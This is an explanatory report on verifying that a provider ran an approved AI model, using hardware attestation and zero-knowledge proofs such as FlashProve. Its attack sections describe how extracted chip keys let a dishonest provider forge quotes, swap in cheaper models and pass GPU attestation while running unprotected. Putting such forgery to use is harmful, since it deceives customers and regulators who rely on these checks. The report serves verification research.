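# Combining hardware attestation with cryptographic proofs to verify AI systems

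## What an attestation says and what a proof says

Remote attestation and cryptographic proofs both let the operator of a computer give a distant party evidence about what the computer has done. In attestation, a chip signs a statement about the software it is running. In a cryptographic proof, the operator provides a mathematical object that anyone can check and that nobody could feasibly have produced if the claim were false. Such evidence is relevant to AI services because the companies that run the largest language models often keep them on their own machines, where the people who rely on the answers cannot inspect them.

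Suppose a provider serves a closed model with weights $W$, the billions of numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. A regulator has examined and approved this model. A customer later sends a prompt $x$ and receives an answer $y$. The customer or the regulator wants to know whether the model with weights $W$ produced $y$ from $x$. The provider, who claims that it did, is the prover, and whoever checks the claim is the verifier.

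A provider can save money by cheating. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists several ways: sending the request to a smaller model when demand is high, storing the weights at lower precision, skipping layers, cutting the context short, or returning a cached answer to a similar question. If the provider does any of these rarely, a customer cannot detect it from the text alone. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun et al.) is motivated by the same concern about cheaper substitutes. An intruder on the server could also alter the output before it reaches the customer, and an outside evaluator cannot confirm that the model it tested is the one the public gets, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) points out.

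### Remote attestation, step by step

Attestation depends on an enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), which is a part of a processor or a whole virtual machine that the chip isolates from the computer's owner. The owner can switch an enclave off but, if the hardware works as designed, cannot read its memory or alter what it runs. Intel's SGX isolates a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a virtual machine with its own operating system. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs, including the H100 and B200, have a confidential mode that extends this isolation to the GPU, where most of a language model's arithmetic is done.

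Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe AMD's version in enough detail to follow it from end to end. When the virtual machine starts, a small separate processor on the AMD chip hashes its initial memory page by page. (A hash is a short fingerprint of some data; nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same one.) Each step folds in the result of the step before:

$$d_i = H(d_{i-1},\ H(p_i),\ a_i,\ \ldots)$$

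Here $H$ is the hash function SHA-384, $p_i$ is the content of page $i$ and $a_i$ its address, and the dots stand for the page's type and permissions. The final value is the measurement, and it changes if the same pages are hashed in a different order. In a typical launch, the measurement covers the firmware, the operating system's kernel and the options passed to it, the small file system the machine boots from, and the processor's starting state.

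The verifier then sends a nonce, a random number used only once. Software inside the enclave passes the nonce to the chip in a 64-byte field whose contents the software chooses. The chip returns a quote, a signed record of about a kilobyte that contains the measurement, the 64 bytes, the firmware versions and usually an identifier of the chip. Nobody could have known the nonce in advance, so the quote cannot be an old one. The 64 bytes can also hold the hash of something longer, such as the key of an encrypted connection, so the verifier can confirm that the connection ends inside the enclave.

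The chip signs the quote with its attestation key, which it derives from secrets that AMD fused into the silicon and from the firmware versions in use. AMD's root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the chip's key. The verifier follows these certificates up to the root, checks that AMD has not revoked any of them, and checks the signature on the quote. If these checks pass, the verifier confirms that the measurement equals the expected value, the nonce is the right one, debugging is off, and the firmware is recent enough to have no known vulnerabilities. AMD is the root of trust, because the whole check assumes that its keys, factory and firmware are trustworthy.

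Someone must also compute the expected value, a hash of the software, in advance. This requires source code that the verifier can inspect and a build process that produces identical bytes every time. A correct hash is of little use if outsiders can't read the program. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré built a chat system whose client checks quotes from both an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 before it sends anything. They concede that their demonstration still required trust in Microsoft's Azure, because the virtual machine ran closed-source code.

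The measurement covers what the virtual machine starts with, so it normally leaves out the weights $W$, which are loaded afterwards. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) recommends that the enclave hold a generic loader that can run many different models. A quote over such a loader carries the same measurement whether the provider loads the approved model or a cheaper one. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) addresses this by having the enclave hash the weights once at startup and sign that hash together with a nonce. The verifier then relies on both the chip's attestation of the program and the program's signed hash of the weights.

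### The cost of confidential mode

Isolation reduces speed somewhat, mostly because the hardware must encrypt traffic between chips. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran identical workloads on one machine with eight B200 GPUs and Intel TDX, with the protection on and then off. A model of 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. Arithmetic on the GPU ran at full speed. The loss occurred at the links, where each job that the main processor submitted to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. Serving software that submits many small jobs per token lost 30 to 40%, and most of that loss disappeared once the software bundled the jobs together. Both authors work at Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company. They did not time attestation itself, which Biderman and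 colleagues found added two to six seconds at the start of each chat.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), a study from Mozilla, found a larger slowdown. Throughput fell from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second (15%) for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 994 to 820 (17%) for a 30-billion-parameter one. The paper gives these drops as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the lower figure. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) found an intermediate slowdown of 4 to 8% on the H100, which shrank as batches and inputs grew. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same tendency on the H200. The chips, models and loads differ too much for a clean comparison, but the B200 runs suggest that much of the spread depends on how well the software was tuned.

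### Commitments and proofs

A proof about a secret model starts with a commitment, a short value $c$ that fixes the weights without revealing them. The provider computes $c = \mathrm{Com}(W; r)$ from the weights $W$ and random bits $r$, and publishes it. The commitment is hiding if $c$ reveals nothing about $W$, and binding if the provider cannot later find other weights that fit the same $c$. FlashProve is an open-source prototype from Anthropic and several partners. According to Help Net Security, its commitment to a 400-billion-parameter model takes up 6.5 MB, and the provider needs about 39 minutes to compute it, once per roughly 16 million requests.

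With each answer the provider then sends a proof of this statement:

$$\text{the prover knows } W \text{ and } r \text{ such that } c = \mathrm{Com}(W; r) \text{ and } y = f(W, x)$$

The function $f$ is the whole procedure that turns weights and prompt into an answer. In a commercial service, it also takes a hidden system prompt and the random numbers used to choose each word, and a full statement has to fix those too.

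Completeness means that the verifier accepts an honest prover's true statement. Song sets a design target that an honest service should fail to produce a proof at most once in $2^{20}$ responses, because a provider who cannot prove an honest answer looks exactly like one who is cheating.

A proof system is sound if the verifier accepts a false statement with only negligible probability, whatever the prover tries. For a committed model, soundness alone is not enough. Because $c$ is far shorter than $W$, a great many sets of weights fit the same $c$, even though nobody can find a second one. The claim that some weights fit $c$ and turn $x$ into $y$ might therefore be true for almost any $y$. Cryptographers instead require knowledge soundness, which means that one could, in principle, extract such weights from any prover who convinces the verifier. Because the commitment is binding, those are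 the weights the provider committed to.

A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. Formally, this means there is a simulator, a procedure that knows only the public values $c$, $x$ and $y$ but produces output that no one can distinguish from a real proof. A reader learns nothing else from the proof because they could have run the simulator instead. The designer chooses which values are public. FlashProve hides the weights but not the architecture, and Anthropic warns that the time a proof takes could leak something about the weights (Infobae, *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió*, 2026). FlashProve's proofs are zkSNARKs, which are short zero-knowledge proofs that need no exchange of messages. Generating them takes about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary serving.

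### Secret sharing and multiparty computation

Secret sharing splits data into shares so that fewer than a set number of them reveal nothing. The simplest kind uses addition modulo a number such as 101. To share the secret 42 between two servers, the data's owner gives the first a random number, such as 77, and the second 66, because 77 + 66 = 143, which leaves 42 after subtracting 101. Either share alone is a uniformly random number and carries no information about the secret. In other schemes, any three of five shares, for example, can recover the secret. If two servers each hold shares of two secrets, each server can add its two shares to get a share of the sum without communicating with the other.

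Secure multiparty computation (MPC) builds on this to let several parties compute a result from their private inputs without revealing them to each other. Two servers could hold shares of $W$ and $x$ and run the whole model without either seeing the weights or the prompt. Multiplying two shared values, unlike adding them, requires the servers to exchange messages, and a language model consists largely of multiplications. Communication is therefore a large part of the overhead, as *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes. Chrapek and colleagues consider MPC impractical for language models at present and write that it cannot deal with attacks on integrity. The second point holds for protocols that assume every party follows the instructions. Stronger protocols, which add more overhead, detect a party that deviates, as long as enough of the others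 are honest.

### The exact content of each kind of evidence

Suppose the verifier holds a valid quote with measurement $m$ and user data $d$. Strictly, this shows only that a key certified by the chip's maker signed $m$ and $d$. If that key never left its chip, then a genuine chip launched software with hash $m$, and software in that enclave supplied $d$. This condition can fail, since researchers have already extracted keys from such chips. Concluding that $y$ came from $W$ on $x$ requires three more premises. First, the software with hash $m$ must run the model faithfully and report hashes correctly. Second, nobody can have subverted that software after launch, and Asad and colleagues stress that a quote provides no evidence about this. Third, $d$ must tie together this $W$, $x$ and $y$.

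A valid proof is directly about $W$, $x$ and $y$, and it assumes nothing about the prover's chips or programs. It also doesn't establish what physically happened. Song writes that the statement is "not about which GPU executed what". It shows only that the prover has a correct computation, which could have been run on any machine, perhaps after the answer was sent. A provider could draft $y$ with a small model, run the large one over the draft to confirm that it would have chosen the same words, and prove the result. Song considers this legitimate, and it is hard to see what the customer would have lost.

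The proof also establishes only its exact statement, which a reader can't infer from "proof accepted" alone. FlashProve's $f$ is a version of the model rewritten in integer arithmetic, and its outputs can differ from those of the model as served. Song's $f$ follows the served arithmetic, but under the default settings the statement allows errors in just under half of the computation.

Both kinds of evidence identify code or weights by a short value, which is useful only if the regulator knows what it refers to. The regulator must have recorded that $c$ is the commitment to the weights it approved, or that $m$ is the hash of code that someone has reviewed.

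### Correct results, secrecy, and place and time

A verifier or a prover may want any of three things from these methods, and a method can provide one without the others. One is the correct result, $y = f(W, x)$. With an attestation quote, assurance that the result is correct depends on trusting the hardware maker and the software. With a proof, it depends on mathematics, and with stronger forms of multi-party computation (MPC), it depends on enough participants being honest.

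Enclaves and proofs also differ in what they keep secret and from whom. A zero-knowledge proof hides the weights $W$ from its reader, but it doesn't hide the customer's prompt $x$ from the provider, who needs $x$ in the clear to compute the answer and the proof. An enclave can protect both $W$ and $x$ from the owner of the machine. Attestation then serves to control the release of secrets to the enclave, as well as to inform the verifier. In the design of Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the weights are encrypted in ordinary storage, and a key server releases the decryption key only to an enclave that presents an acceptable quote. The customer's software can apply the same test before it sends a prompt. Not every AI accelerator supports this yet. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a workaround that uses a small trusted loader. For now, this leaves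 the company relying on its compute providers to secure the building and the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines. MPC provides secrecy without trust in any chip, provided the servers do not pool their shares.

The last is knowledge of where and when the work ran, which matters little to a customer but a great deal to an inspector who wants to account for particular chips. A proof doesn't show where the work ran. If the statement includes a nonce from the customer, the proof must have been made after the request, but it shows nothing more about timing. A fresh nonce in a quote likewise shows that the signature was made after the request, and the quote can also identify the chip. AMD's quotes normally carry a unique chip identifier, though AMD lets cloud companies sign with an alternative key whose certificate omits it. Even with the identifier, the verifier needs a separate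 record of which building the chip is in.

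## How attestation fails when nothing else backs it

The assumptions behind a quote can fail separately, and a verifier who has no other evidence loses something different each time.

### Four kinds of failure

In the mildest case, an attacker reads the memory of one machine's enclave and learns a customer's prompt $x$ or the weights $W$. The chip still signs true quotes, so a verifier who only cares whether $y$ is correct loses nothing as long as the attacker can read the memory but not change it. The harm spreads if other machines hold the same secret. Secret Network, a blockchain for private contracts, keeps one master key in the enclaves of all its validators. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) took a private key from a single node's enclave and used it to obtain the master key, which ended confidentiality for the whole network. An AI provider is in a similar position,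 because every server that runs the model holds a copy of $W$.

Losing the attestation key is much worse. Whoever holds it can sign any measurement and any user data on an ordinary computer without an enclave. A provider could run a cheaper model and present a valid quote for the approved one. The key holder can also obtain secrets, because key servers and customers' software release them to any machine that presents an acceptable quote. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, recounts how the team behind the 2025 WireTap attack joined Secret Network's test network with a forged quote and received its secret seed.

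A dishonest maker can fake attestations without attacking anything. Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that the maker knows each chip's attestation key or the secret behind it, and could also certify a key for a chip that does not exist. An intruder in the maker's key store could do the same, as could a government that compelled the maker to help, which is one reason rival states distrust each other's chips. The verifier then loses both correctness and secrecy on every chip from that maker, however well guarded the chip is, and the same maker runs the revocation list. Asad and colleagues describe SEV-SNP as replacing trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one. Researchers cannot demonstrate this failure in a laboratory as they can the others, so its likelihood is a matter of judgement.

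Finally, a quote can be genuine and still not support what the verifier concludes from it. A chip will sign the hash of a backdoored program just as it signs any other. The measurement may also miss something that matters. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) mentions an attack by Takekoshi and colleagues in which a malicious host inserts code into the virtual machine's kernel through configuration tables that the measurement leaves out. Or the server may be in the attacker's own garage. Flashbots, a company that builds software for Ethereum, observes that attestation from there looks identical to attestation from a large data centre, but the chip's protection assumes that no attacker can touch the hardware.

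### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

In 2018 Foreshadow, a software-only attack, read attestation keys out of Intel's SGX. Intel responded with processor updates and new keys. *SGAxe* later broke SGX attestation again with a different software attack.

The three physical attacks of autumn 2025 exploit a design decision, which is harder to correct. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory modules. Current server chips encrypt what they write to memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. Chuang and colleagues call this a step back from Intel's older consumer chips, one that Intel accepted to raise protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. The attacker only observes memory traffic in WireTap and TEE.fail, but interferes with it in Battering RAM and can then read and write protected memory.

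All three attacks require someone to open the server, but the equipment is cheap. The interposers for WireTap and Battering RAM cost $50 to $1,000 (Keysight, 2025). WireTap takes under 45 minutes, according to the forum post. For TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000 on second-hand parts, which they assembled with tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

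| Attack | Hardware | What the researchers obtained | Maker's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (September 2025) | Intel SGX on 3rd-generation Xeon, DDR4 memory | The key that signs SGX quotes | Intel: out of scope |
| Battering RAM (autumn 2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV, DDR4 memory | Read and write access to protected memory, which on SGX puts attestation keys within reach | Intel: out of scope, though an optional mode on newer chips helps |
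| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel SGX and TDX on 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5; DDR5 memory | On Intel, the key that certifies quote-signing keys; on AMD, signing keys from inside a virtual machine | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| EPYC Milan extraction (May 2026) | AMD's first processors with SEV-SNP | The root seed of a chip's attestation keys | AMD: no action necessary |

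Intel and AMD differ in the TEE.fail row because they keep the attestation key in different places. Intel's attestation software runs in enclaves, which, as Sakurai explains, keep their keys in main memory, where an interposer can observe them. AMD's attestation key stays in a small separate processor on the chip, so on AMD, TEE.fail leaked a virtual machine's secrets but did not let the researchers forge quotes. On Intel, they took the key from a machine with the status "UpToDate", so even a verifier who required every available patch would have accepted their forgeries. That key certifies the keys that sign quotes, so they could create as many signing keys as they liked.

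The Milan extraction does not require physical access. Shen and Qin assumed an attacker with full administrative control of the host, including the ability to install old firmware. A cloud operator has this control, and a successful intruder might get it. Without buying special equipment, they obtained the root seed from which AMD derives every attestation key that a given chip will ever use.

AMD had designed these keys to survive flaws in its firmware. Within each layer of firmware, the chip starts from a secret $s_{255}$, which in the lowest layer is the root seed, and hashes it repeatedly:

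$$s_{i-1} = H(s_i)$$

Firmware version $v$ receives only a value derived from $s_v$ and the values below it. Computing values further down the chain is easy, but computing higher ones would require inverting the hash. If an attacker breaks version 3, AMD can release version 4, and verifiers can refuse anything older. The version-3 secrets are then useless for forging a version-4 quote. An attacker who has the root seed, however, can compute the key for any version, including versions that AMD has not yet released. If a verifier demands the latest firmware, the attacker can forge a quote with the latest version number. A firmware update cannot change the seed, which is fixed in the silicon.

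AMD replied on 29 April 2026 that its expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", because the attack depends on a flaw the company had already disclosed in 2021. It does, but it also defeats AMD's remedy for that flaw. AMD had raised the version number so that breaking the old firmware would not give access to newer keys, and extracting the seed gives that access. Shen and Qin demonstrated the full chain only on Milan, and found that an extra check in the later Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors blocks the first step. Buhren and colleagues had obtained the same seed in 2021 by tampering with the power supply, which requires opening the machine.

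### Whether the attacks reached GPUs

Neither the three physical attacks nor the Milan extraction took a key from a GPU. TEE.fail defeated NVIDIA's confidential mode, but through the host processor. A verifier of a confidential AI service checks two quotes, one from the processor and one from the GPU. The GPU's quote shows only that a genuine GPU somewhere is in confidential mode. The link between that GPU and this particular enclave depends on software inside the enclave, and the processor's quote is the only evidence about that software.

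Once Chuang and colleagues could forge Intel's quote, they presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. This let them pass NVIDIA's attestation while running their workloads without protection. The applications they broke this way included a language model front end built on dstack, a toolkit for running software inside Intel TDX. A dishonest AI provider could keep one real GPU for signing and run a cheaper model on unprotected machines, deceiving the customer without compromising the GPU's key.

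### The makers' position on physical attacks

Intel and AMD do not dispute the results. Intel said in response to WireTap and Battering RAM that its memory encryption offers limited secrecy and no integrity protection against someone with physical access. It had published this limit in 2021 and declined to register the attacks as vulnerabilities. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains that position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigation because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's threat model.

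Asad and colleagues point out that SEV-SNP's threat model treats the cloud operator as untrusted when it runs the hypervisor but trusted when it houses the machine. These assumptions are consistent, and they are reasonable if the feared attacker is an intruder on the network or a single corrupt administrator. They make less sense if the operator itself is the suspect, as when a regulator checks an AI company that owns its servers.

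The set of attacks that the hardware defends against also changes over time. After BadRAM, an earlier memory attack, AMD added a check for duplicated memory addresses at startup, and its attestation quotes now show whether the check ran. According to Shen and Qin, Battering RAM gets past such checks because its interposer creates the duplicates while the machine is running.

### Does key extraction make attestation worthless?

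Soon after WireTap, a discussion on the forum of the Polkadot blockchain appeared under the title *Intel SGX seems dead for blockchain applications*. Spelled out, the argument for a verdict of this kind, extended to attestation in general, runs as follows:

1. Researchers have extracted attestation keys from genuine, fully patched chips.
2. Anyone who holds such a key can forge quotes that a verifier will accept.
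3. The prover under scrutiny could obtain such a key.
4. Makers cannot repair the chips or withdraw stolen keys in time.
5. Therefore a quote is no evidence about what the prover ran.

TEE.fail shows that attestation keys can be extracted and used to forge attestations. The dispute is whether this particular prover could have such a key, and whether the hardware maker can do anything about it.

Patches and new keys do work against many software flaws. Shen and Qin list several attacks on SEV-SNP that AMD answered with updates and higher version numbers, so that verifiers could refuse unpatched machines. But this only helps if verifiers actually refuse them. Unmitigated Risk's timeline of enclave failures records that in 2022 vulnerable Intel machines kept their trusted status for months after disclosure.

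Patches do little against the interposers. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update can change the encryption engine. Sakurai concludes that the fix needs new hardware and that waiting for it is unrealistic as of 2026, since the consumer version of SGX resisted such attacks and Intel has already discontinued it, partly because it was slow. Some newer Xeons have an integrity mode, which Intel (2026) describes as storing a short authentication code beside each line of memory so that the processor can detect altered data. This helps against Battering RAM but not against WireTap and TEE.fail, which alter nothing on the memory bus. Issuing a new key to a machine the attacker still holds doesn't help either, because the attacker can extract that one too.

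Guarded premises are a better defence, because an attacker must reach a server to fit an interposer to it. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Proof of Cloud* that a large cloud company would lose far more in reputation than it could gain by tampering with its own machines. But the guards protect the verifier only if the quote comes from a guarded chip. Otherwise the prover can buy one server of an accepted type, extract its key elsewhere, and use that key to sign quotes for everything else. Proof of Cloud and TEE Anchor are two proposals for tying a quote to a known operator's machines. Someone other than the prover must also control the premises. If an AI company rents its servers, their owner has little interest in helping it cheat, but an AI company that owns its data centres controls the locks and cameras itself.

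Many attackers have no physical access to the server, so they cannot install an interposer, and an enclave on a chip newer than Milan is still a serious obstacle to them. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, reports TEE.fail and still calls enclaves critical to cloud computing. On Milan, however, control of the host's software is enough for an attack, so a cautious verifier would refuse quotes from those chips. A remote attacker could also use a key that someone else extracted, because stolen keys can be copied and sold.

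The argument that a quote is no evidence holds only if a cheating prover is as likely as an honest one to produce a valid quote. Let $q$ be the probability that a cheating prover has a usable key. An honest prover almost always produces a valid quote, so by Bayes' rule a valid quote multiplies the odds that the prover is honest by about $1/q$. If one cheating prover in fifty has a usable key, the factor is about 50, and the quote is strong evidence. If the prover owns the servers, has a good reason to cheat, and can spare a thousand dollars and an engineer, $q$ may be close to 1, and the quote is almost no evidence. The argument therefore applies to the provers a regulator would worry about most, but not to the intruders that enclaves were built to stop.

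### Telling a forged quote from a real one

A verifier who sees only quotes cannot tell a forged one from a real one. The check uses only the quote, its certificates and the expected values. Someone with the chip's signing key can take the verifier's fresh nonce and produce a quote that the honest chip could have signed, so any check that accepts the honest quote also accepts the forgery. Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator on BuilderNet, an Ethereum service that relies on Intel TDX, could use this to trade ahead of users' transactions for profit without being detected.

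Evidence that a key has been stolen has to come from somewhere other than attestation. TEE.fail included a bot that issued forged quotes signed with a real Intel key. In response, Intel updated its revocation list and asked verifiers to fetch a copy dated after 9 November 2025, twelve days after the disclosure. A verifier with the new list rejects the bot's quotes, but the sample checking tool that came with the bot used a stored copy of the old list and kept accepting them. Intel could act because the researchers had announced what they were doing, while a thief who quietly uses a key against one customer gives Intel no such warning.

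The forger's quotes still carry the broken chip's identity, because the maker's certificate ties the key to that chip's identifier, as Sakurai notes. A verifier who keeps records might therefore notice one chip attesting to more work than one machine could do, or appearing under two different operators. A forger who keeps the volume plausible would escape this, and a maker who forges quotes can invent as many chips as it likes. The verifier's remaining option is to check whether $y$ follows from $W$ and $x$, whichever chip produced it.

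## Proofs of inference: what they establish and what they cost

To prove that $y$ follows from $W$ and $x$, the prover turns the model's whole calculation into equations that a verifier can test at a few random points. Most of the overhead comes from this translation.

### From a forward pass to equations

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A forward pass is one run of the network over a sequence of tokens. It consists mostly of matrix products, which multiply numbers derived from the text (activations) by the network's weights and add up the results. The network also applies other functions between these products, such as the softmax, which turns scores into proportions, and steps that round or rescale numbers.

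Proof systems work over a finite field, typically the whole numbers modulo a prime $p$. The floating-point arithmetic that AI software ordinarily uses does not fit this setting, because rounding makes a result depend on the order in which the GPU adds numbers. Designers therefore convert the model to integers first, and the proof covers that integer copy rather than the model that users are served.

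Field arithmetic also wraps around. Modulo 101, the equation $3 \times 40 = 19$ is true, because $120 - 101 = 19$. A prover could use such coincidences to alter the computation and still satisfy every equation. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a prover, built at the company MoonMath.ai, that works modulo a prime $p$ just over two billion. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit integers can already reach a quarter of $p$, so each equation in Sable comes with bounds that keep both sides below $p$. Older systems avoided the problem by using numbers about 256 bits wide, which hold any intermediate value but are slow to multiply.

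### The sumcheck protocol

Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of products. The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier check such a sum without adding it up. Take four weights $w = (2, 1, 3, 1)$ and four activations $x = (1, 4, 2, 5)$, with all arithmetic modulo 101. The prover claims that

$$2\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 4 + 3\cdot 2 + 1\cdot 5 = 17$$

Number the four positions in binary: 00, 01, 10, 11. The weight at 00 is 2 and the weight at 10 is 3, so the line $2+t$ gives both as the first bit $t$ goes from 0 to 1. The weights at 01 and 11 are both 1, which gives the constant line 1. The activations lie on the lines $1+t$ and $4+t$. The prover puts these lines in place of the numbers and sends the resulting polynomial:

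$$g_1(t) = (2+t)(1+t) + 1\cdot(4+t) = t^2 + 4t + 6$$

The verifier checks that $g_1(0) + g_1(1) = 6 + 11 = 17$. It then picks a random number, say 10, and computes $g_1(10) = 146$, which is 45 modulo 101. With the first bit set to 10, the weights are 12 and 1 and the activations are 11 and 14. The prover must now show that $12\cdot 11 + 1\cdot 14$ equals 45 modulo 101, which is a claim about two products instead of the original four.

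The next round treats the second bit in the same way. The weights lie on the line $12 - 11t$ and the activations on $11 + 3t$, so the prover sends

$$g_2(t) = (12-11t)(11+3t) \equiv 68t^2 + 16t + 31 \pmod{101}$$

The verifier checks that $g_2(0) + g_2(1) = 31 + 14 = 45$, picks another random number, say 3, and finds $g_2(3) = 85$. Only one product is left to check. At 3, the weight line equals $-21$, or 80 modulo 101, and the activation line equals 20. Their product is 1600, which is 85 modulo 101, matching $g_2(3)$.

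Suppose the prover had claimed 18. It would have to send a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 18, so it could not send the true one. It might send $t^2 + 5t + 6$. At 10 this gives 55, where the true value is 45, so the prover must then prove a false claim about a smaller sum. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so the prover escapes detection in any round with probability at most 2/101. Solberg's prover takes its random numbers from a field of about $2^{124}$ elements, which makes that probability negligible. A sum of $2^n$ terms takes $n$ rounds, so a million terms take 20 rounds.

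One sumcheck can cover all the entries of a matrix product $C = AB$. The verifier extends the rows and columns by lines as above, which gives functions $\tilde A$, $\tilde B$ and $\tilde C$, and tests the product at a random row $r$ and column $s$:

$$\tilde C(r,s) = \sum_k \tilde A(r,k)\,\tilde B(k,s)$$

An error in any single entry of $C$ changes $\tilde C$ at almost every point. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a review with new measurements, that the prover's work here grows only in proportion to the number of matrix entries. For $n \times n$ matrices, the prover takes about $n^2$ steps, compared with $n^3$ for ordinary multiplication. The matrix products that dominate a model's running time therefore take comparatively little computation to prove.

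In the small example, the verifier still has to check that the weights give 80 and the activations give 20. It checks the weights' value against the commitment. The activations are the previous layer's output, so the verifier checks their value with another sumcheck on that layer, and continues layer by layer back to the prompt, which it knows.

So far the verifier has had to send random numbers. The prover can instead compute each one as a hash of everything it has sent up to that point, which leaves it no practical way to steer the result. This technique, called the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, turns the exchange into a file that anyone can check later.

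### Lookup arguments

The exponentials in a softmax would take many multiplications to express as equations, so provers instead use a table that lists each permitted input with its output. The prover then uses a lookup argument to show that every input–output pair in the computation appears in the table. Lookups also help with rounding. To show that 185 divided by 16 is 11, rounded down, the prover supplies the remainder 9. The verifier checks that $185 = 16\cdot 11 + 9$, and a lookup confirms that 9 lies between 0 and 15.

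Sable relies on a method named LogUp. Random coefficients first compress each pair into a single number. Write $v_i$ for the numbers from the computation, $t_j$ for those in the table, and $m_j$ for how often the computation used row $j$. At a random point $\alpha$ the verifier tests whether

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{\alpha - v_i} = \sum_j \frac{m_j}{\alpha - t_j}$$

If some $v_i$ is missing from the table, no term on the right matches its term on the left, and the two sides differ for almost every $\alpha$. The exception is a false entry that occurs exactly $p$ times, because its terms add up to $p/(\alpha - v)$, which is zero modulo $p$. This is a real risk when $p$ is small, since proving 16,384 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model takes about $7 \times 10^{11}$ lookups, hundreds of times more than $p$. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into groups of about a billion, each with its own counts.

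### A commitment made once

The provider commits to the weights before it answers any request. Sable and FlashProve both start by encoding the weights with a Reed–Solomon code, which lengthens the data so that changing any weight changes a large share of the encoded entries. The provider then builds a Merkle tree by hashing the entries and hashing those hashes together, level by level, until one value remains at the top. When a sumcheck ends in a claim about the weights, the provider reveals the encoded entries at random places (153 in Sable), together with the hashes that connect them to the top value. If the provider had used other weights, the check would almost certainly fail at one or more of these places.

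The prover must open the commitment again for every proof, but this work hardly depends on the length of the text. When Xia and colleagues proved fine-tuning steps, which adjust a small add-on to a fixed model, the work of opening the commitment stayed nearly constant from 64 to 2,048 tokens, while the work on intermediate values grew. Providers can therefore reduce the work per request by proving several requests together. Solberg proved four sequences of 4,096 tokens in 2.74 times the time needed for one.

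Intermediate values account for much of the remaining overhead. The prover has to commit to activations, rounding remainders and lookup results as well as weights. For 16,384 tokens, Sable's prover commits to about $6 \times 10^{11}$ intermediate values, almost twenty for each weight in the model. They do not fit in the GPU's memory, so the prover works layer by layer and recomputes what it cannot store. AI chips are also poorly suited to the arithmetic used in the proofs. Their fastest circuits multiply 8- and 16-bit numbers, and Xia and colleagues note that provers did not use those circuits until very recently.

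### FlashProve

*AViD Workshop 2026* records that Anthropic had publicly committed to building a prototype of provable inference. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. The test model is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters. It is a mixture of experts, a network divided into many blocks of which each token uses only a few, so processing a token involves only about 16 billion parameters. The team started from a version of the weights that a third party had compressed to 4 bits each, then replaced the model's arithmetic with integers and tables. According to Solberg, the proofs use a 64-bit prime, Reed–Solomon codes and Merkle trees.

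On one H100 GPU with 24 processor cores, FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second, taking 223 seconds to prove a batch of 24 requests of 1,024 tokens each. Under the default setting, those tokens are all input, and each proof checks only the one output token that the model ranks highest after them. The GPU therefore certifies 24 output tokens in 223 seconds. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard than whether each token was the model's first choice. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the team saw no measurable difference in speed between the two settings, so the proof arrives minutes after the answer with either one.

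Each proof is about 19 MB, for a text of a few kilobytes. Checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on one, so a customer's ordinary computer is not much slower. One commitment covers 688,127 batches, or about 16 million requests. A single H100 proving continuously would take almost five years to use them up, although a large fleet could do it in days. The limit exists because every opening uses up some of the randomness that hides the weights. Sable lacks this protection, and Solberg estimates that its proofs would reveal closed weights after about 20,000 uses. Song's follow-up design, FlashProve-Next, removes the limit by checking the openings inside another proof.

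Across Anthropic's runs, the proving overhead was about 72 times, compared with vLLM, a widely used serving program, processing the same text on eight H100s. At the heaviest load it reached about 94 times, according to Help Net Security. A provider who wanted to prove everything would need more than 70 additional GPUs for each one that serves the model. Such ratios depend heavily on the baseline. Solberg's prover takes 41 to 50 times as long as his own integer version of the model, but about 90 times as long as a well-tuned 8-bit version on the same GPU.

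#### The two verifiers and the Lean proofs

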